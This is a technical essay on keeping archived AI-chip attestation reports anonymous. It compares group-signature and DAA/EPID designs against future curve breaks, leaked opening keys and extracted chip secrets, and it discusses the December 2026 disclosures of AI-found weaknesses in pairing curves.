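In less than an hour, the faster of these machines could find the two logarithms that open a whole archive of Boneh–Boyen–Shacham signatures. A DAA archive from 100,000 chips would take one such machine about five years, at one run per chip.

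Experts disagree about when anyone will have a machine like this. ForkLog reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warned in November 2025 that elliptic-curve cryptography could become vulnerable by 2028. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that predictions vary widely about when a large enough quantum computer will appear, or even whether it will. Buterin was warning about what could happen, so his date is weak evidence of what is likely. But the disagreement is a reason for caution about long retention. A report signed in 2027 and kept for fifteen years would still be in the archive in 2042, fourteen years after Buterin's date, and would be safe only if the most pessimistic forecasts for quantum computing turned out to be right.

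### The disclosures of December 2026

Until late 2026, a quantum computer looked like the main threat to these curves. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda quotes the agency's list of algorithms for operators to look for in their systems, which includes most 256-bit elliptic curves and explicitly names pairing-based cryptography.

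The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies issued a calmer joint statement, assessing that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Matishak and Martin also point out that the NSA did not claim anyone had broken the listed algorithms, and that it had approved none of them for national security systems.

Google announced on 3 December that Chrome would soon show a warning on websites that depend on certificate authorities using P-256, a common 256-bit curve without a useful pairing. Rumours about the curve were already circulating. According to *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier added that he did not know the details, and that cryptographers call a system broken when it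 is weaker than it was designed to be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the US post-quantum standards. They also said the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's recent results on lattices, the mathematics behind many post-quantum schemes. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

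The next day, Ethereum Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso warned that the BN254 curve "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers" (quoted in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026). They advised users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, to withdraw their money over the following weeks. Drake said that one forged proof could empty the service, and that well-resourced adversaries could carry out an attack. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe.

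Buterin went further the same day, writing that BLS12-381, which Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks, was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin* that Buterin based this on unverified "whisper networks", so his claim is better evidence of what well-connected people believe than of what an attacker can do.

### What the warnings may mean

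Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. He notes that the NSA still accepts P-384, a larger curve, and RSA, an older system based on factoring, as temporary alternatives. The NSA also singled out pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. BLS12-381 has a group size of only 255 bits, and the 381 in its name is the length of its coordinates. Valsorda also argues that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance in building quantum ones.

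Ryan Hurst, a security specialist who has worked on replacing cryptography in large systems, read the same list and found it inconclusive. His *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so it would probably have recommended them again even without a new attack. He guesses that the NSA expects AI to produce more mathematical surprises and knows how slowly governments replace equipment. The cryptographer Adam Back is more dismissive. Martin quotes him calling the speculation "Chinese whispers", because the NSA has excluded P-256 from its approved list since 2015.

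Hurst's objection is reasonable for the NSA's list, but he wrote before the later announcements. The companies have since confirmed that they found real weaknesses, and the foundation has named a curve, BN254. Neither announcement shows that an attack on BN254 is practical. CoinLab describes the foundation's post as a risk warning, with no report of an actual attack. According to Halvorsen, nine Bitcoin developers said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information, but this was before the BN254 warning.

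By public estimates, BN254 started with the smallest security margin of the common pairing curves, so a substantial improvement in the sieve could put it within a government's reach while leaving BLS12-381 out of danger. Buterin's suspicion about BLS12-381 would be right only if researchers had found something far more powerful, so the warning about BN254 is easier to believe on the available evidence.

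Nobody outside a small circle knows which of the two routes has become easier. A faster sieve for pairing fields could explain the warning about BN254, but not a weakness in P-256, which has no useful pairing into such a field. A better attack on 256-bit curve groups would explain both, and would also threaten BLS12-381. It would also fit the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA, which Bellovin takes as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. The rumours about P-256 are unconfirmed, but if they are true, a better attack on curve groups is the more likely explanation.

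The difference affects the choice of curve. If only groups of about 256 bits are in danger, BN462 and BN638 might survive because their groups are much larger. Their larger fields would also help if the sieve has improved, but they would still lose some security. Hurst notes that the agencies also have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, how much of their safety margin is gone, or what an attack would cost. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

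### What this means for reports already stored

If Valsorda is right, a government may be able to open an entire archive of Boneh–Boyen–Shacham signatures on BN254 or BLS12-381 soon, if not already. Even a very expensive attack would be worthwhile, since the attacker would have to run it only twice. A DAA or EPID archive would be somewhat safer at first, because the attacker would have to repeat the attack for each chip.

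If the NSA's wording reflects only its long-standing policy, as Hurst suspects, the old estimates still apply. Reports that use a 256-bit BN curve would then have about 100 bits of protection until someone improved the sieve again or built a large quantum computer. That is enough against any of today's ordinary computers, but it is a poor basis for a fifteen-year promise, because a single advance in 2016 removed more than 20 bits.

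The officials' reassurance is mainly about bank accounts and web traffic. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said people should not worry about their bank accounts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official making the same point. Valsorda suggests that the phrase "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack that already works but few organisations can afford. That would not reassure a chip owner, because foreign governments are among the most likely readers of an AI chip archive and one successful attacker is enough.

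Archived reports are harder to protect than other uses of the same curves. Websites can replace their certificates before anyone forges them, and Tornado Cash users can withdraw their deposits, but chip owners cannot withdraw reports that other people have already copied. EPID reports from the past decade contain tags on a 256-bit BN curve, so anyone who kept them will be able to link them if an attack on that curve becomes practical.

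## What if the opening authority's key leaks years later?

Anyone who steals the opening key can open an archive without breaking the cryptography. In the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme, the key is two numbers, x1 and x2, which together fit in 64 bytes. *Intrusion-resilient public-key encryption* (Dodis, Franklin and colleagues, 2003) suggests that key exposure may be the most likely way for cryptographic systems to fail in practice. DAA and untagged BBS credentials avoid this danger because they have no opening authority.

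### One key for the whole archive

If the authority uses one key for the life of the group, a leak at any time exposes every report signed under it. Suppose 100,000 chips report once a day, as in the earlier example, and someone steals the key in week 300. The thief can open all 210 million reports in the archive by then, along with any that the chips sign later under the same public key. A copy of the key found ten years after the last report would still open all of them.

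The theft may also go unnoticed, because the opening key does not help anyone forge reports and verification continues as normal. The thief needs both the key and the issuer's list to get serial numbers, but the opening authority uses that list, so one break-in could yield both.

Long-lived keys can be stolen even from well-funded organisations. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, using login tokens signed with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. jmason.ie's *CISA report on the Storm-0558 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online* (2024) quotes these findings from the official US review. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021. The Record reported that after months of investigation, Microsoft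 still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

Microsoft could stop the abuse by invalidating its signing key, but invalidating a leaked opening key would not protect reports already stored. Splitting the opening key among several holders who periodically refresh their shares makes theft harder, but a thief who collects enough shares from the same period can still open the whole archive. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) define a security model that fully separates the issuer from the opener and allows keys to be reused across groups, but if several chip makers used the same opening key, one leak would open all their archives.

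### Keys that expire

The authority can limit the damage by changing its opening key every epoch, a fixed period such as a week, and erasing the old versions. Such a key is forward-secure if nobody can recover the erased versions from the current one.

Canetti, Halevi and Katz define forward security for encryption as a game in *A Forward-Secure Public-Key Encryption Scheme*, and the definition carries over to chip reports. The attacker picks two chips and an epoch, and one of the chips, chosen at random, signs a report in that epoch. The attacker then receives every secret the authority holds in some later epoch and has to guess which chip signed. The key is forward-secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing at random.

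The security game covers only epochs before the theft. Canetti and colleagues note that a thief who takes every secret that exists at a given moment can read anything encrypted in that period or later, because the legitimate holder has no other secrets to decrypt with.

An authority needs time to investigate, so it cannot erase each week's key as soon as the week ends. The retention window is how long a report may remain openable. With a window of 26 weeks, the authority in week 300 can open reports from weeks 275 to 300, and so can anyone who steals its keys that week.

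The term "forward-secure group signature" usually refers to a scheme that protects the members' signing keys, not the opening authority's key. *Practical Forward Secure Group Signature Schemes* (Song, 2001) introduced the idea. Each member runs its key through a one-way function at the end of every period and erases the old version, so someone who steals a key in week 300 cannot forge a signature dated week 200. Without this protection, a single stolen key casts doubt on every earlier signature. A dishonest member could also publish its own key and blame a thief for whatever it had signed.

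In Song's scheme, the group manager uses the same secret key to open signatures from any period. *Forward-Secure Group Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which members' keys evolve, but a single tracing key created at setup opens signatures from every period. Sanders studies another kind of time limit, in which the manager can switch off a member's right to sign for chosen periods, but this does not limit the opener's power either. A regulator who asked for a "forward-secure" group signature could therefore get one whose opening key never expires.

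### A fresh key pair every week

The simplest way to make opening keys expire is to generate a new pair for each epoch. This works with the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme because a chip's credential depends on the issuer's secret and has nothing to do with x1 and x2. The chips don't have to join again when the opening key changes. Each week:

1. The authority picks new secret numbers x1 and x2 and computes the points u and v for which u^x1 = v^x2 = h.
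2. It signs u, v and the week's number, and publishes them.
3. Each chip checks the authority's signature, encrypts its credential value, A, with the new points, and states the week in its report.
4. The verifier checks the report against the points for that week.
5. When the retention window closes, the authority erases x1 and x2.

Getting the right key to every chip is harder than generating it. If a chip accepted any key it received, an attacker could send one whose secret half they knew and open whatever the chip then signed. The chip therefore needs a permanent copy of the authority's signature-checking key to verify the keys it receives. The natural place for that copy is the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and starts every security check.

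Old keys are also a risk if chips keep using them. If a chip still used the week 300 key in week 310, a thief who had stolen that key could open the chip's new reports. The chip can prevent this without a trustworthy clock by storing the highest week number it has seen and refusing keys from earlier weeks. An owner with something to hide might also want the chip to use a key that the authority has already erased, because nobody could then open the report. The verifier can prevent this by sending the current key with its nonce and rejecting any report that uses another key.

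The authority also has to give every chip the same key. If it secretly gave one chip a unique key, it could recognise that chip's reports by checking which key they matched. Publishing the weekly keys in a public log would let owners check that their chips received the same keys as everyone else's.

Some data centres may keep their chips offline for months, so those chips would need their weekly keys in advance. On BLS12-381, u and v take up 96 bytes together, so a manufacturer could load eight years of keys at the factory in about 40 kilobytes. But the authority would then have to generate all the secret halves before the first report and guard them for years. If it instead generated keys only 13 weeks ahead, a thief in week 300 could open reports up to week 313.

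### One public key and a tree of secrets

In 2003, Canetti and colleagues avoided the delivery problem with a scheme in which the secret key changes over time but the public key stays the same. A chip encrypts its report with the public key and the current week's number, so the authority has nothing new to send.

They arrange the weeks in a binary tree, in which each position has two children below it until the bottom row. The key for any position can produce the keys for its two children, but a child's key cannot produce its parent's. The weeks follow a path that visits each position before its children, and finishes everything below the left child before moving to the right. At the end of a week, the authority derives the two children's keys, if there are any, and erases the parent's. With seven weeks, it works like this:

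| Week | Position for this week | Keys the authority holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Root |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 00, 01, 1 |
| 4 | 01 | 01, 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 10, 11 |
| 7 | 11 | 11 |

In week 3, for example, the authority has erased the keys for the root and position 0, so it can no longer open reports from weeks 1 and 2. It can still open reports from week 3, switch to the key for position 01 in week 4, and use the key for position 1 to produce the keys it needs for weeks 5 to 7.

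The one-way step from parent to child uses a pairing. The authority picks a secret number α and publishes two points, P and Q = P^α. A public function H turns the name of each position into a point. The root's key is S = H(root)^α. To make the key for position 0, the authority picks a random number r and computes two points:

- R0 = P^r
- S0 = S·H(0)^r

It then erases S and r. To recover S from S0, a thief would have to divide out H(0)^r. The best known way to find that value is to compute r from R0, which requires solving a discrete logarithm problem.

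To encrypt a value m in week 2, the chip picks a random number k and puts P^k, H(0)^k and m·e(Q, H(root))^k in its report. To recover m, the authority has to remove the factor e(Q, H(root))^k. It pairs P^k with S0, which gives e(P, H(root))^(αk) multiplied by e(P, H(0))^(rk). It then pairs R0 with H(0)^k, which gives e(P, H(0))^(rk), and divides the first result by the second. This leaves e(P, H(root))^(αk), which equals e(Q, H(root))^k because Q = P^α.

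Each additional level adds one point to the key and one to the report. With eight levels below the root, the encrypted part of a report contains at most nine points and one field element, or about a kilobyte on BLS12-381. The encrypted part of the original group signature contains three points.

### A leak in week 300

Suppose a group of 100,000 chips runs for eight years, or 416 weekly epochs, with a retention window of 26 weeks. A tree with seven levels below the root has only 255 positions, so the authority uses one with eight levels, which has 511, and leaves the last 95 unused.

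In week 300, the authority needs to open reports as far back as week 275, so it stores the five keys it would have held in week 275. The first opens only week 275, and the others cover weeks 276–290, 291–321, 322–384 and 385 to the end. To open a report from week 290, the authority derives that week's key from the second key, then erases the working copy. The five keys contain 27 points in total, less than three kilobytes, and the authority never stores more than nine keys at once during the eight years.

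The table compares what happens under four designs if a thief copies everything the authority holds in week 300. For the first three, a key means a pair (x1, x2). The last column gives the work needed to compute the keys from their public halves without stealing anything.

| Design | Keys held in week 300 | Weeks the thief can open | Public keys a chip needs | Discrete logarithms to open all 416 weeks |
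|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent key | 1 | 1–416 | 1 | 2 |
| Fresh keys, made week by week | 26 | 275–300 | 416, one a week | 832 |
| Separate keys, all made at the start | 142 | 275–416 | 416, at the factory | 832 |
| Tree | 5 | 275–416 | 1 | 1 |

All three expiring designs protect the roughly 192 million reports from weeks 1 to 274, even if somebody kept copies. With fresh weekly keys, the thief can open about 18 million reports, compared with 210 million under a permanent key.

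The designs differ in how long the damage continues after the theft. If the authority makes its keys week by week and gets the thief out of its systems, the thief won't have the new key for week 301, and the damage stops even if nobody knows about the theft. If the thief stays for another ten weeks, the damage extends to week 310. With the tree, a thief who breaks in once can open every report until week 416. The authority can prevent this only by discovering the leak and replacing the public key in every chip. The Microsoft case suggests that nobody should count on a quick discovery.

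Canetti and colleagues also describe a way to reduce the 142 keys in the third design to one. The authority encrypts each week's key under the key of the week before, stores the result in a public file, and keeps only the oldest key it still needs. This reduces secret storage, but a thief with the key for week 275 can decrypt the later keys one at a time, up to week 416. Someone who computed the key for week 1 could decrypt every later key the same way, so an attacker would need two logarithms instead of 832.

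Starting a new tree each year would be a reasonable compromise for chips that receive yearly firmware updates. Week 300 falls in the sixth year, which ends in week 312, so the thief could open 38 weeks of reports instead of 142. Intrusion-resilient encryption, proposed by Dodis and colleagues, addresses the same weakness by combining forward security with key insulation. Key insulation requires a second device to help with every key update, so a thief who breaks into the first machine alone cannot compute its future keys. The public key stays fixed here too.

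### From encryption to a group signature

The tree is an encryption scheme, and few published group signatures include anything like it. *Fully Forward-Secure Group Signatures* (Libert and Yung, 2012) is a likely exception, because its title suggests that more than the signing keys evolve.

One difficulty is that a chip has to prove, in zero knowledge, that the encrypted value is the A from its own valid credential. Otherwise a dishonest chip could encrypt nonsense, and nobody would find out until the authority tried to open the report. The tree encrypts field elements produced by the pairing, but A is a point on the curve. A designer could perhaps have the chip encrypt e(A, g2) instead. The authority would then compute the same pairing for every A on the issuer's list and look for a match. The proof would still have to link the encrypted value to the credential, and somebody would have to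 show that the combination is secure.

Libert and Joye met this mismatch in a related problem in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*. They wanted to encrypt curve points under arbitrary names, but the existing pairing-based schemes could not do this in a form that suited their proofs, so they encrypted the signer's identity bit by bit. For a group of a million members, each signature takes up 68 kilobytes, so the 210 million reports in the example would fill about 14 terabytes.

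### Message-dependent opening

Libert and Joye were working on Sakai and colleagues' 2012 proposal for a different way to restrict the authority. It divides the power to open signatures between an opener and an admitter. The opener still holds an opening key but cannot identify a signer without a token for the signed message. The admitter can make a token for any message but cannot open signatures. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019) gives the full account of the original scheme.

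In an automated car park, for example, each customer could enter by signing the date with a group signature. If someone commits a murder there, the admitter issues a token for that date, and the opener can then identify everyone who entered that day. Visitors on other days stay anonymous, even to the opener.

A token works on every signature of the same message, which is the main difference from splitting a key among several holders. Holders of a split key have to cooperate each time they open a signature. The chips in the example sign 700,000 reports a week, so investigating one week would take 700,000 joint operations. With a single weekly token, the opener could do the same work alone, but the admitter cannot approve opening one suspicious report from that week without exposing all the others.

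How many reports a token opens therefore depends on the choice of message. Each attestation report contains a unique nonce, so a token for the full text would open only one report. A token for the week would open too many. A regulator might do best with a label such as "week 300, computation over the limit", which the verifier could check against the rest of the report. The admitter would issue tokens only for violations, so the opener could never identify the chips behind compliant reports. In the published schemes, a token matches the whole signed message, so a designer would have to adapt them to match only the label while still signing the whole report.

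The scheme should satisfy two security definitions. Under the first, a dishonest admitter cannot tell which of two members signed a message, even with the master secret for making tokens and every member's signing key. Under the second, a dishonest opener cannot tell either, even with tokens for any number of other messages. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening Directly Imply Timed-Release Encryption* (Imura and Emura, 2025) proves that the second guarantee also prevents anyone with the opener's key from forging a token. A thief who steals the opener's key and tokens in week 300 can therefore identify the signers only of reports for which the admitter has already issued tokens.

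This does not make the keys expire, because a thief who also steals the admitter's master secret can make tokens for any past week. To combine the two ideas, the admitter could make all 416 weekly tokens at the start, erase the master secret, and then erase each token when its retention window closes. Canetti and colleagues credit the same trick for ordinary encryption to Ross Anderson. In week 300 the admitter would hold 142 tokens, and a thief would need both those tokens and the opener's key to read anything from week 275 onwards. The chips would need only one public key, as with the tree.

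Emura and colleagues built one version on the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham signature. It allows unlimited tokens and takes up 3,636 bits (about 455 bytes), but only at an 80-bit security level, which is too low for a new system today. Another version needs about 10 kilobytes and limits the number of tokens in advance. Emura and colleagues also assume that whoever generates the keys is honest. Anyone who kept a copy of all the setup data could act as both opener and admitter.

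Splitting the admitter and opener roles between two parties offers little protection if the same government can give orders to both. It would offer more under a treaty, where a chip owner's own country could act as admitter and an international inspectorate as opener.

### What expiry cannot do

Every design with expiring keys relies on the authority to erase them, and the authority cannot prove to outsiders that it has. It can open a test report to show that it still has a key, but no test can show that every copy is gone. The authority might generate its keys in front of observers, inside a sealed hardware module designed not to export them. The chip owners would then have to trust the module's maker, and the observers could confirm only what happened while they were present.

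Backups are a more ordinary danger. In the 2007 journal version of *A Forward-Secure Public-Key Encryption Scheme*, Canetti and colleagues remark that users who want to keep reading their old encrypted email have to store the first secret key somewhere safe. With the tree, that key alone can open the attestations from every week. An authority with fresh weekly keys has a similar problem if its technicians follow the normal practice of making and keeping regular backups. A backup made in week 200 contains the keys for weeks 175 to 200, so if they do this every 26 weeks and keep every copy, the copies together contain every key the authority has erased.

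The authority will also have reasons to break its own rule. If investigators learn in week 350 that someone smuggled chips in week 250, the reports from week 250 might show which ones, but nobody would be able to open them. Police and courts may press for longer windows or order the authority to preserve its keys. The authority could instead open suspicious reports before the window closes and keep only the results. With the weekly tokens of message-dependent opening, the admitter could also preserve the token for one disputed week and erase the rest, although the opener would also have to keep its key.

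Expiry doesn't stop an attacker from computing an opening key from its public half, because the public half never disappears. With separate weekly keys, opening all 416 weeks takes 832 logarithms instead of two. At 28 minutes each on the faster of the hypothetical quantum computers in the previous section, that would take about 16 days instead of one hour. An attacker with ordinary computers could share more of the work between the logarithms, so a collision search would take only about 20 times as long as for two, and a number field sieve might take hardly any longer. Opening one particular week still takes only two logarithms.

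An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can break the tree more easily than the original scheme. The public key contains P and Q = P^α, so a single logarithm gives α and with it the root key. The attacker can then derive the key for every week, including those the authority erased. If the recent warnings about pairing curves are right, the tree would still protect against a thief but not against a government that can compute α. Fresh weekly keys are therefore the better choice on pairing curves wherever the authority can deliver them, because they limit what a theft exposes to 26 weeks and somewhat increase the computation needed for the mathematical attack.

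## What if a chip's own secret is extracted after it is retired?

Chips are harder to guard than an opening authority's key, which can stay in one secure building. Data centres resell old processors, scrap broken ones and occasionally lose some to thieves. In DAA and EPID, each chip holds a secret, f, that can identify every report the chip has signed. Someone who extracts f from a discarded chip can therefore pick that chip's reports out of an archive, even if the mathematics behind the signature is still secure.

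### One chip's whole history

The attacker checks whether K = B^f for the base B and tag K in each report. By week 300 in the earlier example, the archive holds 210 million reports. At 10,000 checks a second, one processor core would check them all in about six hours and find the chip's 2,100 reports. The attacker already has the chip and its serial number, so they don't need the joining records to identify it.

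Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors and published the results. Each extraction exposes only one chip, but the processors in a training cluster work on the same job at the same time. If the reports include operation counts, an attacker could use reports from a few chips to tell when the whole cluster was busy.

Brickell and Li argue that theft or a change of owner is no reason to revoke an EPID key, because the chip is still genuine. That makes sense for a verifier who only wants to know whether the hardware is authentic, but it means that the buyer receives the same secret f that was used to sign the seller's reports. AI companies replace their best chips after a few years, so a chip could be resold a decade before its reports leave the archive.

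### Revoking a chip with the same test

Verifiers use the same test to reject chips whose secrets have leaked. In EPID, a revocation manager keeps a list of leaked secrets, and anyone with a copy of the archive can use the list to find those chips' earlier reports.

Brickell and Li intended this loss of privacy as a penalty, but when the buyer of a resold chip extracts its secret, the penalty falls on the seller. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), an earlier account of the scheme, also leaves this effect out of its security model for simplicity. In the model, revocation has no effect on old signatures, so the security proof does not cover what happens to an archive.

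EPID has a second list for chips whose secret is still unknown. Brickell and Li give the example of an attacker who uses an extracted key to get a content-protection key from a server, then builds that content key into a program for copying films. Investigators who find the program can trace the content key back to the signature that obtained it, although they don't know f. They add that signature's B and K to the list, and from then on every chip must prove in zero knowledge, for each listed pair, that its own f doesn't satisfy K = B^f.

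This second method is much safer for an archive. A report proves only that its signer was not on the signature list at the time, and nobody can check it against a later version. By contrast, anyone can test a newly published secret against every stored report. However, each new entry on the signature list increases the computation needed to sign and check every later report. Brickell and Li accepted this because they expected revocation to be rare.

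### Full and selfless anonymity

Cryptographers have two standard definitions of anonymity, and they differ on whether a signer should stay hidden after its secret leaks. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Foundations of Group Signatures*, set out the stronger one, full anonymity, in 2003. It is a game:

1. The attacker receives the group's public key and the signing keys of all its members.
2. The attacker can ask the opening authority to open any signatures.
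3. The attacker picks a message and two members. One of the two, chosen at random, signs the message.
4. The attacker can request more openings, but not of that signature, and then guesses who signed.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of naming the second member when the second member signed, minus the probability of doing so when the first member signed. Guessing gives an advantage of zero. An attacker who is right three-quarters of the time, whoever signed, has an advantage of one half. A scheme is fully anonymous if the advantage is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power. Bellare and colleagues conclude that this also rules out linking, because anonymity and unlinkability are technically the same property.

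The weaker definition, selfless anonymity, comes from Boneh and Shacham's *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation* (2004). The attacker can obtain other members' keys, but never those of the two members it is trying to tell apart. It is called selfless because members may be able to recognise their own signatures, but not anyone else's. The definition therefore does not guarantee any anonymity to a chip's former owner if someone extracts the chip's secret.

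In Boneh and Shacham's scheme, part of a chip's credential, A, is also its revocation token. A report contains T1 = A·u^r and T2 = v^r, where r is random. Anyone who knows A can check whether e(T1/A, v) = e(u, T2), which is true only for that chip's reports. Verifiers use this check to reject revoked chips, and a thief who extracts A can use the same check to find that chip's reports in the archive.

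The same is true of EPID. Brickell and Li define its anonymity with a similar game, and explain that the attacker must not receive either challenged key because they could then immediately test which key made the signature.

The Boneh–Boyen–Shacham group signature better protects a retired chip's anonymity. A thief who knows a chip's A still can't tell whether T1, T2 and T3 encrypt it, because that would require breaking the Decision Linear assumption. Boneh and colleagues proved full anonymity, except that their attacker can't ask for openings. This could matter if a regulator opened reports for outsiders, since an attacker might alter someone else's report and submit it for opening.

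Full anonymity also requires that the random numbers a chip used can't be recovered from it later. If the chip computed them from its permanent secret and the verifier's nonce, a thief who extracted the secret could compute them again, repeat the encryption and check whether the result matched the stored report.

For years, no scheme combined full anonymity with revocation by verifiers alone. Kitagawa, Sakai and colleagues solved this in *Fully Anonymous Group Signature with Verifier-Local Revocation* (2021) by using key-private encryption, in which a ciphertext doesn't reveal whose public key produced it. This allows the signing secret to be separate from the revocation secret. A chip can hold a public key and encrypt a known value with it in each report, while the group manager keeps the matching secret key as the revocation token. Someone who takes the chip apart finds only the public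 key, which can't decrypt anything. The manager's collection of tokens is then as dangerous as an opening key, because it can identify the chip behind every report.

### Revocation that leaves old reports alone

Backward unlinkability means that revoking a chip doesn't expose the reports it signed earlier. Nakanishi and Funabiki's *Verifier-Local Revocation Group Signature Schemes with Backward Unlinkability from Bilinear Maps* achieves this by giving each chip a different revocation token for each epoch.

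Suppose the chip's secret is x, and h_j is a public point for week j. The chip's token for that week is h_j^x. Each report contains T4 = g^δ and T3 = e(g^x, h_j)^δ, with δ random. A verifier who has the token can tell whether the chip made a report by checking whether T3 = e(T4, h_j^x). If the manager revokes a chip in week 300 of 416, it releases that chip's tokens for weeks 300 to 416, one week at a time. Nobody can feasibly use them to calculate the token for week 299 or any earlier week, so the chip's first 299 weeks of reports stay anonymous. Verifiers compute one extra pairing per report for each revoked chip.

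Nakanishi and Funabiki argue that members should keep their past anonymity if they leave voluntarily or if someone steals their key. Their scheme protects a theft victim from everyone except the thief, because someone who extracts the secret x can raise all 416 public points to that power and produce the tokens for every week, including past ones. Their security game lets the attacker revoke the challenged members after the week in question, but never take their keys. The scheme therefore provides selfless anonymity, with a revocation list that does not expose a revoked member's past attestations.

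Kitagawa and colleagues' scheme has backward unlinkability and full anonymity, so it can protect old reports both from anyone using the published tokens and from whoever extracted the chip's secret.

### Lattice versions

Lattice schemes hide a secret behind small random errors instead of discrete logarithms, which should protect it from quantum computers, but this change alone doesn't help once the secret has been extracted. In the scheme from *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), each signature includes a tag t = M·x + e, computed modulo a number q, where x is the member's tracing key, M is a fresh public table of numbers and e is a list of small errors.

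A toy version has q = 101, x = (7, 30) and a matrix M with rows (12, 5), (40, 9) and (3, 77). Multiplying M by x gives 32, 45 and 8. Adding the errors 1, −1 and 2 makes the tag (33, 44, 10). Someone who knows x subtracts M·x and gets back 1, −1 and 2, which are all small, so the signature came from this member. The wrong key (8, 30) gives −11, −41 and −1, which aren't all small. With real sizes, someone without x can't distinguish the tag from random numbers, but someone who has x can identify all of the member's signatures.

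This is intentional, because the group manager can release x so that others can search for one suspect's signatures without opening everyone else's. Members can also claim their own signatures later. Claiming conflicts with full anonymity, because if a chip can prove that it signed a report using only its signing key, anyone who extracts the key can prove it too. Tran and colleagues suggest that selfless anonymity may be the most that traceable signatures can offer. They also found that an earlier lattice proposal put the same tag in every signature by the same user, so those signatures could be linked without a stolen key.

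Other papers adapt existing designs to lattices. *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID* reports that its signing is up to 1.4 times faster than that of a comparable lattice version of DAA. *Verifier-local revocation group signatures with backward unlinkability from lattices* (2022) builds from lattices the kind of scheme that Nakanishi and Funabiki built from pairings. Tran and colleagues note that schemes with verifier-local revocation support only groups whose membership is fixed at the start. A chip maker would then need a new group for each production batch, so each chip would be anonymous among fewer chips.

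| Scheme | Anonymity | Can a thief with the chip secret find its old reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Boneh–Boyen–Shacham group signature | Full, if the attacker can't request openings | No |
| Boneh and Shacham | Selfless | Yes |
| EPID and FIDO's version of DAA | Selfless at most | Yes |
| Nakanishi and Funabiki | Selfless, with backward unlinkability | Yes |
| Kitagawa and colleagues | Full, with backward unlinkability | No |
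| Tran and colleagues | Selfless | Yes |
| BBS credential without a tag | Unconditional, with no opening authority | No |

### Secrets that change every week

A scheme with tags can still protect old reports if the chip replaces f every epoch and erases the previous value. This applies the idea of a forward-secure opening key to the chip. The signing keys in Song's scheme and in the lattice scheme by Ling and colleagues also evolve, but their purpose is to prevent backdated forgeries.

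Bellare and colleagues point out that Song's definition is too weak, because it requires only that nobody can recover an old key from a newer one. Suppose a key has two parts, and each update irreversibly scrambles the second part, but signing uses only the first, which stays the same. Someone who steals the current key can't recover the old ones but can still forge signatures for any past date. An evolving key could fail to protect anonymity in the same way if the part that produces the tag never changed.

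Changing the chip's secret f is awkward because the issuer's credential certifies one particular f. The chip could rejoin the group every week, or join 416 times at the factory and store a credential for each week. On BLS12-381, an EPID-style credential and its f take about 144 bytes, so eight years of them would need about 60 kilobytes. A thief in week 300 would find the secrets for weeks 300 to 416 but none from earlier weeks. The manager could revoke the chip by publishing those secrets without exposing its older reports.

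However, changing the secret every week would undermine EPID's list of suspicious signatures. If investigators listed a report from week 290, the chip that signed it could truthfully prove in week 291 that its new secret didn't match. A regulator who wants to exclude suspect chips without knowing their secrets would need longer epochs or another way to recognise the chips. With a fully anonymous scheme, a chip doesn't need to change its secret to keep old reports anonymous, although doing so could still prevent backdated forgeries.

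### Erasing a secret from silicon

A secret burned into fuses can't evolve. If a chip derived weekly secrets from a fused value and the week number, much as the H100 derives its attestation key, the secrets would differ each week, but anyone who extracted the fused value could recompute them all. For a secret to evolve, each new version has to depend on something the chip can destroy.

Rewritable memory inside the root of trust would be the simplest solution. External memory is riskier, even if the chip encrypts what it stores there. If the encryption key is in fuses, someone with an old copy of the memory can extract the key and recover the secrets the chip was supposed to have erased.

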